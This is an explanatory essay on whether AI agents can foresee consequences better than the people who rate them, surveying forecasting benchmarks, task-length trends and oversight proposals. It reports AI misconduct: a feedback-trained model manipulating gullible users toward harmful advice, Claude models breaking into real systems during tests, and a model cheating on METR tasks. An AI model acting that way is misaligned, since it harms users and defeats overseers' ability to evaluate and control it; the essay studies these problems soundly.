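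"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" reports an experiment with simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users were gullible enough to reward harmful advice. The model was given background about each person, and it learned to recognise the gullible users and encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would hardly show this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed it. Filtering the training conversations with another AI model helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

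Six months after that paper, OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, and the resemblance is hard to miss.

### Newer models and real conversations

Later work with somewhat newer models found smaller effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. After one form of training, real people preferred Llama's sales pitches to those it wrote before the training in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%. On social media, the share of posts with false information rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama.

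These rates are far lower than the 68% and 85% from the shopping adviser. The difference may come from the training, since El and Zou fine-tuned each model once on winning messages and didn't keep training it toward higher scores. Their customers also had no single requirement that a false claim could satisfy. El and Zou counted misleading messages but didn't measure what happened to anyone who believed them, so the study can't show how outcomes changed.

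All the trained models in these studies have seven or eight billion parameters, and companies now sell far more capable ones. Liang and colleagues published the final version of the shopping study in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. No independent team appears to have repeated it on a stronger model.

Some evidence comes from stronger models in everyday use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that risked distorting users' picture of reality or leading them to judge or act against their own values. Severe cases made up 0.01% to 0.1% of conversations, and the rate varied by subject. According to Anthropic, users tended to rate the risky exchanges favourably at the time, but poorly when they seemed to have acted on them.

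That is the same reversal as in the shopping study, but with real people making real decisions. The evidence is weaker because people whose decisions went badly may be more likely to come back and mention it. The study also didn't train a model on the ratings, though it did test a preference model (another name for a reward model). The Decoder reports that this model sometimes preferred a risky answer to a safe one, even though developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

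Some effects appear too slowly to be seen in a single conversation or purchase. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mostly by Google researchers, argues that training still relies heavily on short-term preferences. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI. The doctors became more productive at first but gradually lost some of their expertise. A doctor rating one helpful answer would have had no reason to mark it down for this loss.

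### An experiment that would test foresight

None of these experiments varies how well the agent predicts consequences while keeping the rater's ability fixed. Liang and colleagues came closest, but they varied what the adviser could see in its table only after training had ended. Their experiment therefore shows how a trained adviser uses what it knows, but not whether training a better-informed adviser on the same ratings would have led to worse results.

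A direct test would train several agents that differ in forecasting skill on the same task with the same raters. The task would need consequences that nobody could look up when rating, such as whether a software design is still easy to change after months of new requests. If the argument is right, better forecasters would propose better designs up to a point, because raters can recognise some of the improvement. Beyond that point, forecasts would keep getting more accurate but the designs would stop improving. The designs might even get worse if the most skilled agents learned to find ones that raters overrate.

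## Whether more capable models foresee more than their raters

The forecast gap between an agent and its rater grows only while the agent's accuracy rises faster than the rater's, so a more capable agent won't necessarily bring a larger gap. The size of the gap is also limited, because nobody can predict everything that follows from a plan, and the gap shrinks as both approach the limit of what can be predicted.

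The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out today, the hospital's new booking page has a 70% chance of opening on schedule. A forecaster who puts the chance at p has an expected Brier score of

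0.7 × 0.3 + (p − 0.7)²

The first part, 0.21, is the same for every forecaster because it comes from luck. If the manager forecasts 50%, her error adds 0.04. An agent that forecasts 60% adds only 0.01, so the gap between them is 0.03. A perfect agent would forecast 70% and widen the gap to 0.04. Further progress in AI could not widen it beyond that, but the manager could narrow it by learning more.

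### Forecasts of world events

Most direct comparisons between AI systems and people concern public events that the forecaster doesn't affect, such as elections and interest-rate decisions. The best known is ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Half of its questions come from statistical series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

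In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a difference like the one observed 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with p-values of about 0.15.

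ForecastBench reports accuracy as an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so that higher is better. The first column of numbers below lists the scores given in Harford (2026), *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, and the second converts them back to Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Index | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| Language models with no special tuning | just over 61 | 0.15 |
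| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Certain and right every time | 100 | 0 |

On the index, even superforecasters score closer to guessing than to perfect. Some of the gap between their score and a perfect one is due to luck that no forecaster could remove, and nobody knows how much.

The human forecasts in this comparison all date from a single day in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The AI systems have answered different questions since. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It also notes that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which is more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by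 early December.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it makes some fair points. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and teams did consistently better than individuals in randomised trials. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI systems get multiple attempts. With more than 500 entries, the top one probably owes part of its position to luck, like the best-looking of 100 plans.

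### How much of the skill comes from market prices

Good Judgment also complains that AI systems may be repeating prediction market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that a forecaster who repeated the market price on these questions would score 70.93 on the index. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, scoring 5.67 and 4.67 points above the copying score. The superforecasters had also seen the prices. Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the market price doesn't reveal how the system produced it. The system may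 have used the price it was shown or looked up a live one, and outside developers don't publish what their systems were given.

ForecastBench's own simple models, which lack the tournament entries' research tools, scored 68.1 on market questions when they could see the market price. Without it, they scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) claims more broadly that leading models added close to nothing beyond the price from 2024 to 2026, and that their contribution did not rise with scale.

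The Financial Times tested an AI system on predicting the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, and it matched the market but did not beat it. According to Good Judgment, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers, judging by its own explanations. Before the bank cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s.

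Nobody bets on the consequences of a hospital's Plan A, so there are no market prices for them. If an AI system forecasts well mainly because it reads such prices, that skill will give it little advantage over a manager judging the plan. The same would apply to most of the advice, code and business plans that raters see.

### The lead of professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, provides more recent human data. In its tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, but they can still look up any market prices.

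| Season | Professionals' lead over the bots, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The professionals' lead over the bots in the second quarter of 2025 was too large to plausibly be chance (p = 0.00001). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead in summer 2026 was so small that it could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The best individual forecasters are still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

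Forecasters with equal average scores can still differ widely on single questions. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A bot that matches the professionals on average but clearly beats them on a third of the questions predicts better than they do in many cases, which is enough for the forecast-gap argument.

The bots' progress is also only partly due to better models. Metaculus enters simple bots that give a commercial model a standard prompt and a news summary. One won in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026, because outside developers had built more elaborate systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised ones. An agent that writes plans for hospitals would probably forecast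 more like the general models, unless its developers gave it research tools like those of the specialised ones.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. That prediction has held so far. ForecastBench shows probable parity between AI and people, and the professionals at Metaculus are still nominally ahead, though a 20-point human lead vanished in about a year.

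In 2025, the forecaster de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). At that time, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville describes the cup as more of an exhibition than a strict test, and he works with a company that builds such agents.

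The results so far don't show whether AI will pull ahead. A rapid rise to parity followed by a plateau would suggest that both sides are near the limit of what can be known about these events, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The bots' small gain between spring and summer 2026 was not statistically significant, but two seasons are too few to establish a plateau.

### Most raters are not superforecasters

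For the training of agents, ordinary people are a better comparison than superforecasters, because the people who rate AI systems are mostly contractors and users. Ordinary people score 62.8 on ForecastBench, and the best AI systems score 68.8. An agent that equaled superforecasters would foresee more than most of its raters, at least about public events. A model with no special tuning scores slightly below ordinary people, so it would not have this advantage.

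Limited time puts raters at a further disadvantage. De Neufville says that in half an hour a language model can do research and analysis that would take him a week. One agent read Amharic election results in PDF files to answer a question about Ethiopia. The hospital manager has an afternoon, and the shoppers and evaluators in the training experiments had minutes. Developers could hire superforecasters to rate plans instead, but Alexander says a team's work on one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks.

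A model that acts as rater may improve along with the agent, because developers can replace it whenever they replace the agent. Two copies of the same model should forecast equally well if they have the same information and equal time to think, so any gap between them comes from what the agent has read or worked out that the rater hasn't. A reward model trained once on human comparisons doesn't improve with the agent, because it keeps imitating the people who made those comparisons.

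Closing the gap between the agent's foresight and the rater's doesn't guarantee good outcomes, because both can make the same mistake. Alexander observes that the best human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI went on to solve one. A rater and an agent who both made that error would have agreed in their forecasts and still approved the wrong plans.

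### Predicting what a plan will change

To decide whether to approve Plan A, the manager needs to forecast how it would change the number of patients who miss a follow-up appointment next year, not the number itself.

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions of this type about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was ahead of the average smart person. Parity on ForecastBench therefore doesn't show parity in predicting the consequences of plans.

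Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Hospitals that switch systems in one weekend may be the ones with the most spare staff, so their patients may do well because of the extra staff rather than the switch. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see how the outcome differs.

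Scientific experiments provide better evidence about consequences, because somebody intervened and recorded the result. But the forecaster usually had no part in the intervention, so predicting the result falls between predicting an election and predicting the effects of one's own plan.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a task much like a rater's. Groups of five researchers predicted which of two ideas in their own field would work better, spending about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority votes were right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than chance. The paper's AI system was right on 64.4%. A composite of the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, reached 60.0%.

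The system judged 29 pairs correctly (64.4%) and the best researchers 27 (60.0%), a difference too small to rely on. Its seven-pair advantage over the majority votes is more persuasive. The researchers' poor results also fit Si and colleagues' finding that reviewers overrated AI-generated research ideas when judging them on paper.

The natural sciences offer less support for a large gap. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts predicted about 20% of experimental results correctly, and some models, without web search, did marginally better. But the experts were much better at judging which results they could predict. They were right 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of the time on those they considered least predictable, whereas the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. A rater with that ability could decline to judge plans whose consequences she couldn't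 foresee, if the training allowed it.

*Edustories* (2026) reports that experts still predicted the outcomes of real classroom cases better than language models did. Individual experts reached 57.3% to 64.2% accuracy, compared with 45.7% to 58.0% for the models, and were especially good at recognising lasting success. The best model tested, Qwen-3-30B, is much smaller than today's leading systems, so a stronger one might close the gap. But a rater can know things about people and institutions that the agent doesn't, as the hospital manager knows her staff.

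Models may also get the direction of an effect right but not its size. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had language models stand in for the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. Each treatment moved the simulated participants in the same direction as the real ones, but the size of the shift could be wrong. Knowing the direction is enough to reject a harmful plan, but choosing between two helpful plans also requires some idea of how much each would help.

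These studies compare models with people at one point in time. *TasteVal* (2026) measures change over time, using a test in which models predict the score a machine-learning experiment will achieve. Their error on the test's scaled measure has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers also estimated how low the error could go by running 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random starting conditions. The scores varied enough that even an ideal forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. So the agent's foresight is improving in this field, but randomness in the results limits how accurate it can become.

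### Predicting the effects of one's own actions

An agent that proposes a plan has to predict what its own actions will do. How well agents have predicted this depends heavily on whether a computer or people will respond to those actions.

Training can make an agent better at predicting how a computer will respond. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), it raised a model's accuracy on command-line tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%. When repairing a mail server, the trained model predicted that changing the routing settings alone would fail, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it consults those settings, so the model changed a different setting. Before the training, the model had this order backwards and ran out of time. Few managers could have foreseen that detail, so this looks like a forecast gap, though only over the next few steps.

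Other people's choices are harder to predict. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) used Diplomacy, a board game in which every player's moves take effect together. An agent tried out its plans in a game simulated by a language model, and the researchers then replayed its orders in the real game. When the model wasn't given the other players' moves, it overestimated how well the plans would work. Using its predictions to choose among possible moves helped mainly when its input included everyone else's moves. The models also misjudged the effects of actions nobody had taken, which is a serious weakness when comparing plans, because only one of them will be carried out.

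Agents also tend to overestimate their chances of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. Every model was overconfident. Overconfidence shrank across successive Claude models as they became more capable, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out longer work and found that some predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time.

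An agent this overconfident could still foresee more than its rater. If it overrated every plan by the same amount, it would rank them correctly. The more important test is whether it is more confident in the attempts that succeed. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, though the differences were not always significant.

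*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured how well agents' confidence predicted success, both across different tasks and across repeated attempts at the same task. The agents were small models doing simulated household chores. Their score was the probability that a successful attempt had received higher confidence than a failed one, so 0.5 is chance. Across different tasks, an untrained agent scored about 0.83 in the first few steps. Across attempts at the same task, it scored 0.53 at the first step, where the attempts had hardly begun to differ, and 0.65 over all steps. Using only the number of steps taken so far as the predictor gave 0.75.

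A rater usually compares several answers to the same request, so the weaker result is more relevant. An agent may know that replacing a hospital's appointment system is risky without knowing which of its three plans will go wrong. However, the models were small and were tested before any training in self-prediction, and different plans would probably be easier to tell apart than repeated attempts. The scores also measure the agent's predictions against what happened, not against a rater's predictions, which might have been worse.

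Stronger models can still misread their own situation. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed several incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that it was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A person who looked at the same evidence might have foreseen the damage better than the models did. But recklessness can also mean foreseeing some of the consequences and giving them too little weight, which a more accurate forecast would not have corrected.

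## Whether longer tasks widen the gap

A task can be long in two ways, and they affect the forecast gap differently. The *forecast horizon* is the time between an action and the consequence someone is trying to predict. *Task length* is how much work the task takes, measured in steps or in the hours a skilled person would need. Pension advice takes ten minutes to write, but its main consequence may be forty years away. Repairing a large program can take weeks, though a test may show within a minute whether the latest change worked.

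Distant consequences are hard for everyone to predict, so a long horizon may leave the agent with little advantage over its rater. But a long task also gives the rater more to read than she has time for.

### Why skill may matter less at long range

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that better reasoning brings diminishing returns as the time horizon grows. They were disputing scenarios in which an AI system takes control by out-planning people, but the argument also applies to an agent and its rater.

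As the horizon grows, they say, making the best possible prediction at first takes more skill and data. Eventually events become chaotic, and even a sophisticated forecaster can't beat a simple rule of thumb. Weather is their main example. Anyone can forecast the next hour by looking out of the window. Large computer simulations are most useful over days to weeks, and beyond that the seasonal average does as well as anything. On this view, the forecast gap would be small at short range, widest at medium range and small again at long range.

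Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with an AI chief executive competing against one whose human chief has AI engineers and advisers. They expect AI to have a large advantage in engineering, where people can judge the work on its merits, but a much smaller one in long-term strategy. But their human executive has AI help, which an ordinary rater may lack.

Barak and Edelman's evidence from people is weak. In Swedish military entrance tests, men who became doctors averaged 7.4 for cognitive ability and men who ran firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, though the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that long-range decisions depend less on this kind of ability. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, offers another explanation, which is that executives may also need charisma and firms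 may accept lower test scores to get it.

The same page corrects the curve. Finding the best rule of thumb for a chaotic system can be difficult, so the skill needed for the best forecast doesn't necessarily fall, but the benefit of extra intelligence does. This correction doesn't change the prediction about the forecast gap, because the gap is a difference in accuracy. AI Impacts adds that the smaller benefit isn't zero, and that people are bad at predicting many things that aren't chaotic.

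### How far ahead anyone can predict a pinball

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they determine the result. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, worked out how fast this happens in a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the distance L between neighbouring disks is at least 5 cm.

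Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the ball's path is off by a small distance d. Because the disk is round, the estimate of the angle at which the ball strikes it is off by at least d/R. The bounce doubles that error, to 2d/R. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the estimate of its position is off by at least

L × 2d/R = 5d

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An error the width of an atom becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, more than the radius of a disk. Nobody can set up the ball more precisely than that, so no intelligence can predict its path for more than 12 bounces.

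Suppose a rater can measure the ball's starting position to within a millimetre, and an agent can measure it a hundred times more precisely. Both can predict the first bounce. After the second, the rater's error is 2.5 cm and she has lost track of the ball. The agent can follow it through the fourth bounce, but after the fifth its error is 3.1 cm and it has lost track too. Measuring a hundred times more precisely adds log 100 / log 5, or about 2.9, predictable bounces, however precise the original measurement was.

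How soon chaos makes prediction impractical depends on the system. AI Impacts says that nobody can predict the weather more than about ten days ahead. Small errors can multiply within a second in parts of the brain, but probably take at least 100,000 years to multiply in the slow movement of rock inside the Earth. There is no fixed number of months after which an agent's foresight stops being useful.

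Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with a flipper and shooting it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. An agent could likewise prefer plans with predictable results, or keep checking and correcting its work. An agent that can adjust its plan every week mostly needs to forecast one week at a time, even if the plan runs for years.

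### Trends that do not settle into noise

Critics of Barak and Edelman's essay object that much of what matters over decades doesn't behave like a pinball. Chaos erases the effects of the starting point in systems that keep returning to the same limited range of states, but wealth and technology have kept growing without settling into such a range. An early decision about them might therefore have large, lasting effects that a better planner could foresee.

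The essay's answer is to divide the future into a predictable trend and chaotic variation around it. A fairly simple rule captures the trend, and over the long run the variation is noise. Complicated rules also tend to be more sensitive to errors in what the forecaster knows. Suppose a forecaster has a 90% chance of being right about each of ten yes-or-no facts. A prediction that depends on a single fact will be right 90% of the time, but a prediction that depends on whether an even or odd number of the ten are true will be right only 55% of the time, because every mistake reverses it. A plan with many interacting conditions can fail in the same way.

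The critics reply that fast and slow processes affect each other. A fast process may settle into a stable state that sets the conditions for a slower one, so a planner can start from the slow process and work backwards to what should happen soon. Neither side has made the argument rigorous, but the critics seem right that distance in time alone doesn't make a consequence unpredictable. If the hospital's new system permanently deletes some patient records this weekend, anyone who knows about the deletion can forecast that the records will still be missing in ten years, even though nobody can forecast the hospital's waiting times that far ahead with any precision.

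People can also test today for some distant consequences. As Barak and Edelman note, a bridge has to stay up for decades, but engineers can test its stability before construction. In such cases the rater can rely on the test instead of her own forecast, although training may then produce designs that do better on the test than in actual use.

### More steps, more things to miss

The thousandth step of a long task may have consequences as immediate as those of the first. Long tasks are difficult for the rater because there is a lot of work to judge and much of it depends on the rest.

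When the evaluation organisation METR measures a task's length, it includes only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. A rater can check each mathematics problem separately, but to judge the six-hundredth change to a program she has to understand at least some of the earlier ones.

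Suppose the hospital chooses Plan B, which moves the clinics to the new system one at a time, and the agent carries it out over several months. The manager reads the summaries and a sample of the changes, so she never sees most of the agent's decisions. How well the ones she does see turn out may depend on what the agent does later. Early on, it proposes to merge duplicate patient entries. That is sensible if it later compares addresses and medical histories, but dangerous if it merges any two patients with the same name and birthday. To rate the proposal, the manager has to guess which it will do, while the agent may already have decided.

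Small oversights also add up. If each step has a 1% chance of an effect that the rater misses, the chance that she misses at least one over n steps is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Steps | Chance of at least one missed effect | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 10 |

The chances in the middle column assume independence, meaning that missing an effect at one step doesn't change the manager's chance of missing one at another. But real oversights cluster. For example, a manager who doesn't understand databases will miss many effects of database changes and fewer effects of other changes. In the extreme case, she misses something at every step of 1% of tasks and nothing in the rest, so her chance of missing anything in a task stays at 1% however long it is. The averages in the last column hold even without independence, as long as the rate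 per step stays at 1%.

That rate may not stay constant either. It would fall if the effects of early steps became visible during the work, and rise if later steps made sense only to someone who had read the earlier ones.

The error in a rating doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of effects the rater misses. Suppose the rater makes a mistake of the same size at each of 100 steps. If each mistake is equally likely to be too generous or too harsh, most of them cancel, and the total error is typically about ten times the size of one mistake. If they are all too generous, the total is a hundred times the size of one. Training favours attempts that the rater has overrated, which makes the second case more likely, and a longer task has more steps at which the rater can be too generous.

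### The agent's own errors compound too

The agent also has to predict how a long task will go before starting it, and its errors accumulate in the same way. Suppose the agent overlooks an effect at 0.5% of steps and the manager at 1%, again independently. The table shows each one's chance of foreseeing every effect.

| Steps | Agent | Manager | Agent's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
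| 10 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 4.7 |
| 100 | 60.6% | 36.6% | 24.0 |
| 140 | 49.6% | 24.5% | 25.1 |
| 500 | 8.2% | 0.7% | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | less than 0.1% | 0.7 |

The agent's lead peaks at about 140 steps and has almost vanished by 1,000. The error rates behind these figures are invented, but the lead would rise and then fall with any two constant rates.

If we count missed effects instead, the gap keeps growing with the length of the task. Over 1,000 steps, the agent misses five on average and the manager ten. This growing difference matters when each missed effect does a little separate damage. But when a single one can ruin everything, as in a security system, neither forecast is much use for a very long task.

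Longer tasks should favour the agent more when the manager rates finished work than when she rates a proposal. With a proposal, both have to forecast every step. By the time the work is finished, the agent has seen how the software responded to each change, so its earlier mistakes in predicting those responses no longer affect its forecast. The manager still has to guess what happened in the steps she didn't read. Both still have to forecast later consequences, such as what happens to patients, but the agent knows more about what was done.

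This advantage depends on the agent keeping track of what it has done, but Kaddour and colleagues found that agents can be badly overconfident about their own work.

Long tasks may also be harder to learn from. Barak and Edelman point out that if any step can lead to a dead end, an agent rewarded only at the end will seldom be rewarded. With a 1% risk per step, about 37% of 100-step attempts would avoid a dead end, but only one in 23,000 attempts of 1,000 steps would. They were writing when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and agents have since become far better at long tasks.

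### How long the tasks have become

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which its fitted chance of success is 50%. This measures the length of tasks the agent can complete, not how far ahead it can forecast.

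By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results, from a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which amounts to about tenfold growth in a year.

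A manager with a four-hour afternoon to rate a 40-hour task has a tenth of the time a person would need to do it. If the trend continued for a year and she still had one afternoon, she would have a hundredth. These fractions exaggerate her difficulty, because reading is usually quicker than doing and METR says agents take fewer actions than people on the same task, but the work can still quickly outgrow the time available for rating it.

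The trend looks more reliable than the exact task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people need. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

An extra hour doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for an agent than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

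METR's own results are also evidence against a constant risk of failure per step. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step had carried the same independent risk, the agent would have had mixed results on nearly all the tasks. Its failures clustered in particular tasks, and a rater's oversights probably do too.

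### Messier work

METR's older tasks had clear instructions and results that a computer could check. Ordinary work is messier, and agents complete less of it reliably. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. On the METR-based estimate for September 2026, leading agents should finish tasks 26.7 hours long 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The real gap could be smaller, because Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a broader index of AI ability and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

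The kind of work can matter as much as its length. OpenAI published internal data on its agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

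Some of METR's newer tasks require judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers most need a rater's forecast for work like this, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Success is easier to define and quicker to confirm in most of the week-long tasks that agents now finish, and a developer can often reward those with an automatic check.

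Even an automatic check can be hard to trust when the task is long. In June 2026, METR couldn't settle on an estimate of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, because the model had cheated on some tasks. METR has several people review any attempt that looks suspicious. Metavert gives the estimate as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. A rater who noticed none of the cheating would have made an estimate more than 20 times as high as that of a rater who caught it all.

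### Where the gap should be widest

METR measures whether agents complete tasks, not whether they foresee the consequences better than a rater does. Any conclusion about how the forecast gap changes with task length is therefore an inference from the arguments above.

The effect of task length on the gap probably varies by domain. Longer tasks should usually widen the gap, provided the agent keeps track of what it has done, especially when the rater can only sample the finished work. If an action has a lasting effect that only the agent knows about, the gap can persist as long as the effect does. If consequences pass through a chaotic system, the gap should peak at a middle horizon and then shrink. When success depends mainly on how particular people will react, a rater who knows them may foresee more than the agent, and a longer task gives her more chances to use that knowledge.

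By this reasoning, Plan A is close to the worst case. The agent would make thousands of small changes over one weekend, and the manager could read only a few of them. The harm would appear months later, but chaos would barely affect the agent's ability to predict it, because the hospital sends no reminders once the reminder routine stops.

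## Whether help from other AI systems lets the rater keep up

Developers could have a team of AI systems help the manager rate the agent's plan by reading the hospital's old code, checking the plan and telling her what they found. If she then knew everything relevant to the plan that the agent knew, training on her ratings would favour the plan with the best prospects. The two best-known proposals for achieving this are amplification and debate. Both have to deal with the fact that a rater can be more capable than the agent at nearly everything and still lack what the agent knows.

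### A better mathematician who cannot find the factors

Suppose an agent picks two 300-digit prime numbers at random, multiplies them and shows the rater the product. The multiplication takes a computer a fraction of a second. No published method could factor a product of this size in a reasonable time on existing computers, and a widely used form of encryption relies on that difficulty. The agent has the primes because it started with them, but the rater sees only the product and has no practical way to recover them, even if she is the better mathematician.

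Now suppose the action turns out well only if the smaller prime ends in 7. Primes this large end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the rater can't tell from the product's last digit which ending the smaller one has. She therefore forecasts a 25% chance of a good outcome for every product the agent could offer. Her expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, while the agent's is 0. As with the cat pictures that might hide messages, she has to give every product the same rating, so training can't favour the good ones.

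As with the Sudoku, the agent could prove its answer, here by handing over the two primes. The hospital manager would find it harder to demand proof for a plan, because every plan has some consequences she understands and others she doesn't, and she can't ask for proof about a consequence that hasn't occurred to her.

Paul Christiano observed that a rater who starts out better informed loses that advantage once the agent thinks for itself. If the manager knows everything the agent knows at noon, and the agent spends the afternoon comparing ways to move the patient records, by evening she again knows less than the agent. The AI systems helping her therefore have to keep up with the agent's thinking while it chooses a plan.

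### Building a forecast from smaller questions

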